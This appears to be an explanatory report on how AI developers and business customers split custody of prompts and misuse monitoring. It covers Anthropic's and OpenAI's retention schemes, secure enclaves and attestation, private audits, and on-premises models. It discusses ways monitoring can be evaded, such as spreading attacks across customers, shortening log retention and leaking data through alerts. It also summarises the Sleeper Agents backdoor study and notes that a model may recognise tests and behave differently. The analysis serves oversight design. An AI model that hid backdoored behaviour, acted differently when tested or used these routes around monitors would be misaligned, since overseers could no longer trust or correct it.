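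Before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS has since reversed this difference. Under the published terms, OpenAI is certain to receive an alert, while Anthropic has promised only that the customer will receive one.

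OpenAI's promise also has more conditions than the preview suggested. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It has two arrangements for this:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff can't read them unless the law requires it.
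- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than their marketing suggests, because each has an arrangement that lets its employees read a business customer's prompts. Anthropic applies this arrangement by default to its strongest models, and customers can opt out through EFS. OpenAI can impose it as an exception.

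Under the exception, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in advance. This is fair to an innocent bank, but it would also give a guilty customer a chance to stop before anyone starts reading.

In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys under the option that stores data on OpenAI's infrastructure. Its current description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the key. For at least one service, OpenAI also says it may keep flagged content and a sample of the remaining requests. These records might not be enough to catch an attack split into innocent-looking pieces. If the sample were 10%, it would include an average of two out of twenty such pieces.

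### The three choices compared

The table shows the standard terms for Anthropic's own API and for Bedrock, plus the two arrangements in which the customer keeps the text. The EFS entries are for a bank that has switched on all three parts.

| | Developer custody (Anthropic's 30-day rule) | Cloud provider custody (Claude Fable on Bedrock) | Customer custody (Anthropic's EFS, own API) | Customer custody (OpenAI's ZDR with PSP) |
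| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the text sits | Anthropic's systems | AWS | The bank's cloud account | Storage the bank controls |
| Who controls access to it | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own key | AWS | The bank, with its own key | The bank |
| Whose software scans it | Anthropic's | AWS's | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Whose staff may read it | Anthropic's approved reviewers | AWS's | The bank's | The bank's |
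| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | AWS | The bank; unclear whether Anthropic gets a copy | The bank in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, but on what grounds is unclear | OpenAI, on the strength of the signal |
| Main cost to the bank | Another company holds its client files | The bank may not be able to fetch AWS's copy | Staff for the alerts; no batch processing | Staff for the alerts; no batch processing |

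### Storage bills, lost features and staff

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and says it doesn't affect API prices or rate limits. The bank's cloud provider charges for storage, for each read and write, and for moving data out of its cloud (egress).

Storing the logs is cheap. If the bank sends 100,000 requests a day with 50 kilobytes of text each, 30 days of logs take up 150 gigabytes, which would cost $3 a month at an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte. Egress, the transfer of data out of the bank's cloud, could cost more. If the scanner runs outside that cloud and reads each request once, 150 gigabytes leave every month, which costs $13.50 at 9 cents per gigabyte. If it rereads the whole 30-day window every day, 4,500 gigabytes leave every month, which costs $405. A bank can easily afford that, but a company whose agents produce a thousand times as much text would want to know how the scanner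 works before signing a contract.

Losing features could be a bigger problem for the bank. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs under EFS, and also when a customer only switches off human review. Batch processing lets a customer submit thousands of requests together and collect the answers later, usually at a lower price, so it is the obvious way to summarise loan files overnight. Without it, the bank would have to send the files one by one through the ordinary API. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents for its customers, doesn't work under EFS either.

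Customer-managed keys disable structured outputs, a feature that makes the model fill in a fixed form, on the most capable Claude models. A bank that feeds the client's income and debts from the summary straight into its lending software may depend on this feature. It can ask for the same format in the prompt and check the result, but some answers will be malformed. The bank's software engineers, as well as its lawyers, should therefore help decide whether to use its own key.

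OpenAI's batch service isn't eligible for zero data retention or for Private Retention. Private Retention also excludes image generation, speech and embeddings, which zero data retention covers. If OpenAI moved the bank from zero data retention to Private Retention, a search tool that relies on embeddings could lose its coverage.

Staff are probably the largest cost. If the scanner produces 20 cases a week and each takes an hour to investigate, the bank needs half of a full-time analyst's time. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers did this work. Gogia commented that zero data retention in OpenAI's system shifts the burden of forensic work but doesn't remove it, and the same applies to Anthropic.

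### When the customer is the problem

Customer custody depends on the customer wanting to stop the misuse. The Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's September threat report had 16 one-person organisations. If one of them had been under EFS, the attacker would have been its security team and would have received the Safety Case. That alert would have helped the attacker by showing which behaviour the scanner detects.

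Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, and someone with 16 free accounts would presumably not qualify. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that PSP is available only to eligible API and enterprise customers. Vetting is a good defence against shell companies, but it is less effective against a real company with a dishonest department or a software firm that resells access to people it hasn't checked.

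OpenAI can at least act on its signal, though it can't see the text. In the earlier example of a million accounts, only one alarm in 53 was real, so OpenAI would do better to ask customers for an explanation before suspending them. Suppose 90% of wrongdoers refuse to share any text, as do 30% of innocent customers, who have promised their own clients confidentiality. A refusal then triples the odds of guilt, raising the probability from one in 53 to about one in 18. That is still far too low to justify cutting off a hospital. OpenAI would need further evidence, such as the severity of the alert, repeated alerts, or a report from a victim.

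An honest customer may ignore the alerts. Banks have more security alerts than they can investigate, and the thief in the example is attacking a retailer, so the bank would pay for an investigation that mostly benefits someone else. If Anthropic doesn't receive a copy of the case, it can't know that nobody has opened it, and the thief can continue until a single request is bad enough for a classifier to block.

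The customer can also withhold the data. It can't easily leave out a request, because every request must pass through the developer's systems to reach the model. But it owns the storage, so it can delete a file, withdraw the key or shorten the retention period. The developer will notice a withdrawn key and can refuse further requests, but a shorter retention period is harder to notice. The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies, so it matters a great deal how short a period those policies can set.

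The slow attacker from the earlier calculation sends five requests a day, 5% of which are flagged, and the alarm goes off at seven flags. Over 30 days, the attacker sends 150 requests and averages 7.5 flags, so the chance of an alarm is about 62%. If the scanner has access to only the last seven days, it covers 35 requests with an average of 1.75 flags, and the chance of an alarm in any given week is about 0.2%. A scanner that kept running totals would avoid this problem, but the totals would be a record that outlasts the text, and the customer might reasonably want to know who holds them.

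Separate storage may also make it harder to link activity across customers. A thief who has keys from ten banks can spread an attack over all ten, so that each bank's logs contain only a tenth of it. Anthropic says EFS looks for attacks that unfold across many sessions and accounts, but doesn't say whether the accounts can belong to different customers. If they can, the scanner has to use some information from one bank's text in another bank's case. If they can't, EFS will miss attacks that Anthropic could have found when it held all the logs itself. The developer custody of June 2026 was better for finding such attacks, and neither company has publicly explained how customer custody compensates for this.

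### The software still reads everything

Even with a customer-managed key, the bank has to let the developer's scanner decrypt the files, because the scanner can't analyse encrypted text. The key lets the bank end that access later, and probably gives it a record of each time the scanner used the key. Cisco's Omar Santos, whom Pogorelec quotes in favour of EFS, describes it as keeping enterprises in control of their data, which is fair if control doesn't mean secrecy from the developer's software.

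This matters less if the bank is worried about which companies see the client's file than if it is worried about how much a leak could reveal. The scanner doesn't expose the file to a new company, because the model already has to read the file to summarise it. But the scanner does expose it for longer, together with everything else the bank has sent that month, so a flaw in the scanner could reveal far more than a flaw in the handling of a single request.

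The bank also has to trust that the software does only what the developer has described. An update could make an alert more detailed or send a copy of the text elsewhere. Hardware can prove to the bank which code is running, but neither company mentioned this in its announcement.

### How well the scanners work

Gogia considers the architecture feasible, because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but he thinks the difficulty is verifying it. Outsiders could verify very little at first because, as The Next Web noted in August, OpenAI hadn't yet published the technical details. The white paper may help customers judge the design, but a description of a detector doesn't show how many attacks it catches.

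Neither company gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate when it announced its system. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo, Stripe and other customers praise the custody of data, which they are well placed to judge. They say hardly anything about how much misuse the monitoring finds, and most of them hadn't used it yet.

An alert without any text also makes errors harder to correct. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer who opened a false alarm could see why the classifier had gone wrong. With EFS, only the bank's analyst can see this, unless the bank reports back to Anthropic. If a scanner mistakes the fraud team's work for fraud, it will keep doing so at every bank that closes the case without reporting the error.

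## Using secure enclaves so that neither side has to hand over its secrets

When a developer's software scans the bank's stored prompts, the bank has to trust the developer about what the software does with them. A secure enclave can replace part of that trust with evidence. It is an isolated area of a computer, designed so that the computer's operator cannot read it, and its hardware can prove to a remote party which program is running inside.

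A bank could use a secure enclave to test a developer's model on private loan files without receiving the weights or showing the developer the files. The developer could use one to check the bank's traffic for misuse and learn only whether there is a problem.

### How an enclave works

Suppose the bank rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs a model on it. The host can examine the machine's memory, as *OpenPcc* (2026) points out, so the provider's administrators could read a client's file while the model is summarising it.

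An enclave's hardware keeps every other program, including the operating system, out of the enclave's memory, and it disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run. Most designs also encrypt data on its way from the processor to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read. The host still manages the memory and sees only encrypted data, but it can tell which parts of the memory the program uses and when. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that this may reveal some information.

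The bank also needs to know what is running inside. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. The hardware combines the hashes in a register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so the final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a component or loads the components in a different order. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip, and the chip maker's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The signed statement, called the remote attestation, should include a random number that the bank has just sent, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement.

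The developer can then make the release of its weights depend on this evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with a security company now called Irregular, describes the procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key management service, which stores keys and controls who may use them.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the service an attestation that contains the public key.
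3. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key. Only that enclave can open the result.

If the check fails, the service does not release the key, so the weights stay unreadable. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the same rule. The bank can similarly protect its prompts by encrypting them with the public key from an attestation it has checked.

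The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and release the key to himself. Running the key service inside an enclave avoids this but requires some difficult engineering.

Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and need protection of their own. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for each GPU to have a unique cryptographic identity, so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the weights. Nvidia's H100 can now produce its own attestation. In the system that Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes, the user's software requests attestations from both the processor and the H100 before it sends any data.

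A small company has published a good example of these checks for its journal app. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded at startup, and Nvidia's evidence for the GPU. It refuses processors with outdated firmware (the chip's built-in software) and sends nothing if any check fails.

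A bank that doesn't want to build all this can use a separate checking service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that relies on one such service, Intel Trust Authority. But when the enclave runs on an Intel processor, Intel is vouching for its own chip.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

An attestation identifies the code running in an enclave but can't show that the code is trustworthy. If the approved program sends a copy of every prompt to a marketing department, the attestation will still be valid.

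Somebody therefore has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all the parties must be able to audit it, and suggest two arrangements. In one, the developer and the cloud provider share the code, so each can check that the other isn't stealing from it, but the bank can't read it. In the other, anyone can read the code, including the bank.

The auditor also has to confirm that the running program comes from the published code, because whoever builds the program could add other code to it. The best protection is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and get exactly the same file. This is difficult because compilers and packaging tools often add small variations. An easier alternative is to have a trusted outside service build the program and sign the result.

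The measurement can also leave out a setting that affects what the program does, in which case an operator can change the program's behaviour without changing its fingerprint. Gloria Z reports that a review of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this problem.

The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5 shows why this would matter to a deployer. If an unmeasured setting switched on the restriction's modified prompts or extra weights, the measurement would be the same with and without them. If the measurement covered them, the bank would see that something had changed. It could find a modified prompt by reading the public code, but if the change were in the encrypted weights, it would learn only that the weights had changed.

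An attestation also covers only one enclave. The operator could run another one beside it without the safeguards, or send a particular customer to an altered version. The bank's software can refuse to connect to anything the bank hasn't approved. A public log of every release makes it harder to target one customer with an altered version, because the bank can check that the measurement it received is in the log.

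Some large companies already run services on these principles. Gloria Z discusses Apple, Google and WhatsApp, as well as the smaller firm Tinfoil. Outsiders can inspect the software that runs on the servers of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. Anthropic's publication, which *OpenPcc* calls a high-level design, contains no measurements of speed or cost.

### A private test on private weights

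The bank has 1,100 loan files with known outcomes. It would prefer not to show them to the developer, because they contain clients' data and because the developer could tune the model to pass a test it had seen. The developer won't hand over the model's weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for this situation and built a prototype. With the bank as the auditor, it works as follows:

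1. An enclave starts from a public software image and attests to a new public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation and uploads its encrypted weights. The bank does the same with its test program and loan files.
3. The enclave runs the test program in a sandbox, a restricted area where the program can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
4. A single overall result leaves the enclave, such as the percentage of correct summaries.
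5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the weights, the test program and the files to this result, and the enclave publishes the statement in a log.
6. When the bank later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

Step 6 would let the bank verify that it is getting the model it tested, whereas statistical tests of an API can only estimate how likely that is. If a provider sent a fifth of requests to a cheaper model, it could not produce a valid statement for those answers.

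The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To fit it into memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through this version and did the same on ordinary machines for comparison.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
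| Four processor cores without an enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost gap between the enclave and a GPU comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for a processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

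If a loan file and its summary come to 2,000 tokens, the bank's 1,100 files and their summaries total 2.2 million. At these rates the enclave would take about two weeks and cost about $128, while the GPU would take three hours and cost less than $3. The bank can easily afford $128, but two weeks is a long time if the developer updates the model often. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

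Model size was the more serious limit in 2025. A leading model needs many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the confidential mode didn't support more than one. That obstacle seems to be going away. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced a pilot on 25 November in which OpenAI's most powerful models process customers' data inside attested confidential hardware. The pilot is meant to protect prompts and answers. OpenAI may be much less willing to take the further step of letting an auditor's program run next to the weights.

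In an optional stage of the protocol, an enclave compresses the developer's full model and attests that the small version came from it. Schnabl and colleagues regard testing the small version as a valid approximation of testing the full one. But the attestation proves only where the small model came from, and in their results the small model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the uncompressed one, partly because of other differences in the set-up. A bank that plans to use the full model should therefore test it directly.

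### How much a score can give away

The developer may worry that a hostile test program could leak the weights. If only the number of correct files leaves the enclave, each run has 1,101 possible results and can reveal at most log₂ 1,101 ≈ 10 bits. The compressed weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 32 billion bits, so leaking all of them would take more than 3 billion runs.

This calculation depends on a strict limit on what leaves the enclave. If the bank also wants to read the summaries the model got wrong, far more information has to leave. Those summaries would be useful, since the bank can't tell from a score of 75% whether the model misses second mortgages or misspells street names. A compromise is to release error counts for a few categories agreed in advance.

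The loan files also need protection from repeated testing. A developer that can rerun the test after every small change to its model will find out which changes raise the score, and can gradually fit the model to the files without ever seeing them. The bank should limit the number of runs and hold some files back.

The signed result proves that particular weights got a particular score on a particular set of files, but not that the test was a good one. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and the attestation would still be valid.

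The same method could support the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, because an auditor's program could analyse the model's activations without the auditor holding the weights. But an auditor looking for a hidden trigger usually doesn't know in advance what to measure, and needs to study many intermediate results before choosing the next test. That work would be very slow under a rule that only one number may leave the enclave. Enclaves are best suited to tests that the auditor can fully specify beforehand.

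Schnabl and colleagues also mention that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, had already used enclaves for evaluation in 2023. They think OpenMined's work lacked generality and was hard to reproduce.

### A misuse classifier that sends out only an alert

An enclave could also let a developer check the bank's traffic without its staff or its other systems reading the text. Take the thief who uses the bank's API key to look for weaknesses in a retailer's network. A private classifier could catch the thief like this:

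1. The software that calls the API encrypts each request for an enclave. The bank's own software checks the attestation first; the thief's probably doesn't bother.
2. Inside the enclave, the model answers, and a classifier scores the request and the answer.
3. The enclave encrypts the text and writes it to storage that the bank controls.
4. A scanning program in another enclave presents its attestation to the bank's key service. If the bank has approved the program, it gets the key and reads the stored requests together.
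5. The scanner finds the requests about the retailer. It sends the bank a full alert, and sends the developer only a category and a severity.

The storage step is necessary because enclaves for private AI usually keep no data between sessions. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, start a fresh enclave without permanent storage for each session, so that no trace of earlier prompts remains. This protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from detecting an attack spread over several sessions.

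OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already has some of these parts. According to Convective, the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects one. If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI can't open the record with its key alone. In principle, the two keys could be combined only inside an enclave, and the bank could check the enclave's code before releasing its key.

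Gloria Z suggests adding a second private system that receives flagged text from the first and decides what to do about it. This would help with false alarms, since a slower and more capable model could recheck the text without any employee reading it.

The attestation proves to the bank that only the approved scanner got the key to the bank's files. If someone has checked the code properly, the bank also knows what can leave the enclave, but it still doesn't learn whether the scanner catches thieves.

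Even short alerts can reveal confidential data. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, so each one can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. At 20 alerts a week, a classifier built to leak data could send out about 133 bits, or roughly 17 characters of text. That is enough for a client's account number but far too little for the file. The timing of the alerts could carry a little more. The bank can reduce the leak by limiting the number of alerts and having the enclave send them at fixed times.

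A scanner that handles images would need a way to send out complete copies of any that OpenAI keeps as possible child sexual abuse material, and the bank can't block this route. The bank's reviewers should expect to find it in the code and check that nothing else can leave through it.

### Measurements of private and low-cost classifiers

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a related system that lets a deployer prove to its users that an open-source guardrail checks every answer its agent gives. Users can't see this for themselves, so the guardrail runs inside an enclave, in a public wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and the answer.

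Jin and colleagues tested it with agents based on GPT-5.1. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, and changed a byte of the attestation and the text of the answer 100 times each. The check detected every change. The enclave made the guardrail and the answers 25 to 38% slower, and producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, but still only 19 cents an hour.

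These figures are little help in estimating the overhead of classifying a bank's traffic privately, because the guardrail's language model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service and the enclave held only the program that called it. The system also isn't designed to hide users' messages from the deployer.

On a set of chat messages, the guardrail caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. The enclave can therefore prove that a classifier ran even if that classifier misses nearly half of the unsafe messages. A dishonest deployer can also study the open-source guardrail to learn how to evade it. Jin and colleagues rightly insist that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety.

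A classifier that shares the model's enclave has to be small, because memory there is scarce. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one that reads the model's activations as it produces each token, so it doesn't need a second language model to reread the text. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The system produced 0.6% fewer tokens per second with 64 users at once and an extra GPU for the classifier.

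This approach suits an enclave because the activations exist only where the model runs and would have to leave the protected area if the classifier ran elsewhere. The enclave would add its own overhead to the 0.6%, but false alarms are a bigger worry. If the bank's agents complete 1,000 honest tasks a day and the classifier flags 5% of them, the bank gets 50 false alerts a day, and the developer gets 50 severity ratings that it can't check against any text.

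### What zero-knowledge proofs cost and reveal

A zero-knowledge proof can also show which model produced an answer, and it requires no special chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt x with y, the developer computes a proof of this statement:

There are weights w that match the published commitment, and the model with weights w gives the answer y to the prompt x.

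The bank can check the proof without having to trust Intel, AMD or Amazon. It learns nothing else about w, though in most schemes it learns the model's architecture.

But the developer has to read the input x to compute the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore protect the developer's weights from the bank but not the bank's loan files from the developer. Misuse monitoring has the reverse problem. The bank could run the classifier itself and prove that the classifier found nothing without showing anyone the text, but it would need the classifier's weights, which the developer wants to keep secret.

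Producing a proof also takes several orders of magnitude longer than computing the answer, according to Gloria Z. If it took only 1,000 times as long, the test that took three hours on a GPU would take about four months.

Proofs might still be useful for spot checks. The developer could commit to its weights and random settings before it answers, and the bank could later ask for proofs of ten randomly chosen answers instead of thousands. If the developer had used a cheaper model for 20% of requests, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

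Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would hide the bank's files from whoever runs the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the technique wasn't mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed required.

| Method | Who can read the bank's files | Who can read the weights | What the bank must trust | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
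| Ordinary API | Developer | Developer | The developer's word | Baseline |
| Secure enclave | Only the approved program, apart from the bank | Developer and the approved program | The chip maker, and whoever checked the code | About twice that of the same processor without an enclave, in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer | Developer | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Several orders of magnitude slower |
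| Homomorphic encryption | Only the bank | Whoever runs the model | The mathematics and the encryption software, but it gets no proof of which model ran | Not yet practical for large models |

An enclave is the only practical choice in the table for a test that has to protect both sides' secrets. Its weakness is that the protection depends on hardware, which people can attack.

### Attacks on the hardware and dependence on its maker

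Designers built enclaves mainly to keep out attackers who control the software, such as an administrator with full rights over the operating system. Someone with physical access to the machine can attack in other ways, such as by listening in on the connection between the processor and its memory. Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2025, and Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to resist people with physical access. Cloud providers rely on cameras and locked cages to prevent such access.

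It therefore matters who owns the building that houses the enclave. In a cloud provider's data centre, neither the bank nor the developer can easily reach the machine, so an enclave is a reasonable way to protect each from the other. In the developer's own data centre, the developer has physical access to the machine the bank wants to keep it out of. If the machine is on the bank's premises, the developer has the same worry about its weights.

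Other attacks need no physical access. A program on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from side effects of the processor's activity, such as how long an operation takes. Chip makers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware, but this protects the bank only if its software immediately rejects machines running the old version. An enclave also can't hide when requests arrive or how large they are. Someone who sees a burst of long requests from the bank's legal department on a Sunday may correctly guess, without reading them, that the bank is dealing with an urgent legal matter.

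All the evidence depends on the chip maker's certificates. Anyone who controls the signing keys could produce a valid attestation for any program, without owning an enclave. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both vouches for the hardware and runs the cloud. The enclave can protect the bank and the developer from each other, but both have to trust Amazon.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people can decide whose attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of two platforms has a 5% chance of having been broken, independently of the other. An attacker would need to break both to fake both results, and the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. But the weights and the loan files are on both platforms, so an attacker could steal them by breaking either one, and the chance that at least one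 is broken is 9.75%. Two platforms therefore make sense when the parties disagree about the score, but one is better when they are mainly worried about theft.

Open designs could reduce dependence on chip makers. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish the designs of security chips. Outsiders can look for flaws in a published design, but they still can't see whether the factory built the chip that way.

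### Secret classifiers, updates and appeals

In a 2026 talk at a USENIX conference, Tetali, who leads the team building OpenAI's private infrastructure, argued that enclaves and encryption can give stronger guarantees than company policy alone. He also named five unsolved problems: trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates. His list deserves weight because he is trying to build these systems and has good reason to want them to work.

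The bank wants to inspect everything that reads its files, including the misuse classifier, but the developer won't publish the classifier because attackers could use it to find what it misses. They can split the program into a public wrapper, which controls what may leave the enclave, and the classifier's weights, which stay secret inside it. The bank can then verify that only an alert leaves. It still can't tell what the classifier detects, which might include things the bank never agreed to, such as signs that the bank is about to switch to a competitor.

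The bank could learn more by testing the classifier in an enclave, just as it tested the model. It might upload 10,000 ordinary requests and receive only the number flagged. If none are flagged, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such requests would raise a false alarm. The developer would have to limit these tests, since a thief with a customer account could otherwise use them to learn which requests the classifier misses.

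Updates are awkward because any change to the code changes the measurement. The journal app described by jer and extro has the approved measurements built into its open-source release, so the company can't change what the app accepts without publicly releasing a new version to everyone. That works for a small service, but a developer that updates its servers every few days would repeatedly ask the bank to approve code its staff hadn't had time to read.

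Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a general-purpose program that loads whatever model it receives and therefore rarely needs to change. The weights and the classifier are then data, so if the attestation covers only the program, the developer can replace the classifier without the bank noticing. The attestation should therefore also include hashes of the weights and the classifier. The bank would then know that the developer had replaced the classifier, though not what the new one does differently.

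If attackers find a way around the classifier, the developer will want to replace it the same day, and a two-week review would leave every customer exposed. The two sides could agree that urgent classifier updates take effect at once, as long as the developer records them in a public log and the wrapper stays the same. Changes to the wrapper would still need approval first, because the wrapper keeps the files from leaving.

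Incidents are harder to investigate inside an enclave because engineers usually find faults by looking at the program's memory and logs, and the enclave blocks access to both. The faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks on ordinary servers. Similar faults in an enclave could take longer to find, unless customers shared examples of bad answers.

Appeals are difficult because the developer has to judge a case it can't read. Suppose the scanner mistakes the bank's fraud team for criminals, and the developer receives a high-severity fraud alert. OpenAI lets customers share their records when they appeal. But a guilty customer could send an innocent conversation and claim that it caused the alert.

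A hash like the one in Jin and colleagues' system could prevent this. The scanner would add a hash of the flagged text to its alert. When the bank appeals, it sends the developer the text, and the developer hashes it again. If the two hashes match, this is the text that the scanner read. The scanner should mix a random number into the hash and give that number only to the bank, so that the developer can't work out short prompts by testing guesses.

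The bank would still have to reveal the conversation to defend itself, and it may have promised its clients never to do that. It could ask for a second opinion from a better classifier in an enclave, but that classifier might make the same mistake if it is similar to the first. If neither side kept the text, there is nothing to hash or reread, and the developer has to decide whether to act on the alert without being able to check it.

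## Running the model on the deployer's own machines

The bank could keep its files away from outside companies by running the model in its own data centre. It could download an open-weight model or buy a sealed installation, whose weights it can't read or copy. In both cases the developer no longer sees the prompts. With open weights, the developer also can no longer change the model or take it back.

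### What the bank can check with a copy of the weights

The bank can use its copy of the weights to run white-box tests whenever it likes, and it can keep the exact model it tested. It can record a hash of the file when it approves a version. If the hash is the same a year later, so are the weights, and the bank doesn't need statistical tests to check whether a supplier has swapped the model.

The bank can keep old versions cheaply. A model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs $2.80 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the bank can run the same loan file through the same version to investigate why the summary left out a second mortgage. It will need the original prompt and settings, so it should log those too. But the faults in a frozen model remain until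 the bank installs a newer version and tests again.

The bank's logs are also more complete than those of an API customer. Someone who steals a key has to send requests through the bank's own server, where the bank can record and block them. But the bank has to choose a misuse classifier, run it and pay someone to investigate the alerts. No developer will warn it that the same thief has turned up at another bank.

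### What the weights leave out

A weights file is far too small to hold all the training text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. That is more than 400 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model's weights file, so nobody could recover most of the text from the weights.

The bank can still test whether a particular page was in the training data. It can calculate the probability the model assigns to each word on the page, and compare the results with those for similar pages written after training ended. If the probabilities are much higher for the older page, it was probably in the training data. The test can't show where the developer got the page or on what terms.

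In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, whether or not they had the model's weights.

Anthropic researchers later showed that a simple classifier applied to the activations could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. The bank could run this kind of test on an open model but not through an ordinary API. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and real tampering might affect the activations differently.

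### Google's disconnected Gemini service

Gemini has been generally available on machines with no outside connection since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Staff bring in the platform's software on a portable drive and check its hash, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

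The customer houses the machine but gets few of the freedoms that come with open weights. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, Google doesn't license its Gemini models to the customer and offers them only where it operates the system. The customer may call the models through an API but may not download any part of them. The bank would have to negotiate separately for the right to keep the version it tested.

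The bank could test Gemini on its 1,100 loan files without sending them out of the building, although it should ask what Google's operators can see. But Google forbids reverse engineering, including using prompts to discover training data, so the bank would break the contract if it tried to make Gemini recite a copyrighted book. Google could suspend the service even if it only suspected a breach. The bank may publish benchmark results only if it explains how to repeat the tests and lets Google test the bank's own public products.

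Google also restricts what customers do with the model, but it has little means of checking when the machine is disconnected. For example, a hospital may use the generative AI services for scheduling but not for clinical purposes, and Google has to rely on the hospital's word or on what its operators notice. Where the service lets a customer switch off the safety filters, Google makes the customer solely responsible for the results.

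Google's rules for protecting its own property are much more detailed. Customers must limit access to the models to people who need it, keep access logs, guard the rooms and report any breach promptly. When the service ends, they must delete the models.

A government buyer should also check which model it is getting. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* includes Gemini Flash-8B, a small model that may do much worse on the buyer's work than the one the buyer tried in the cloud.

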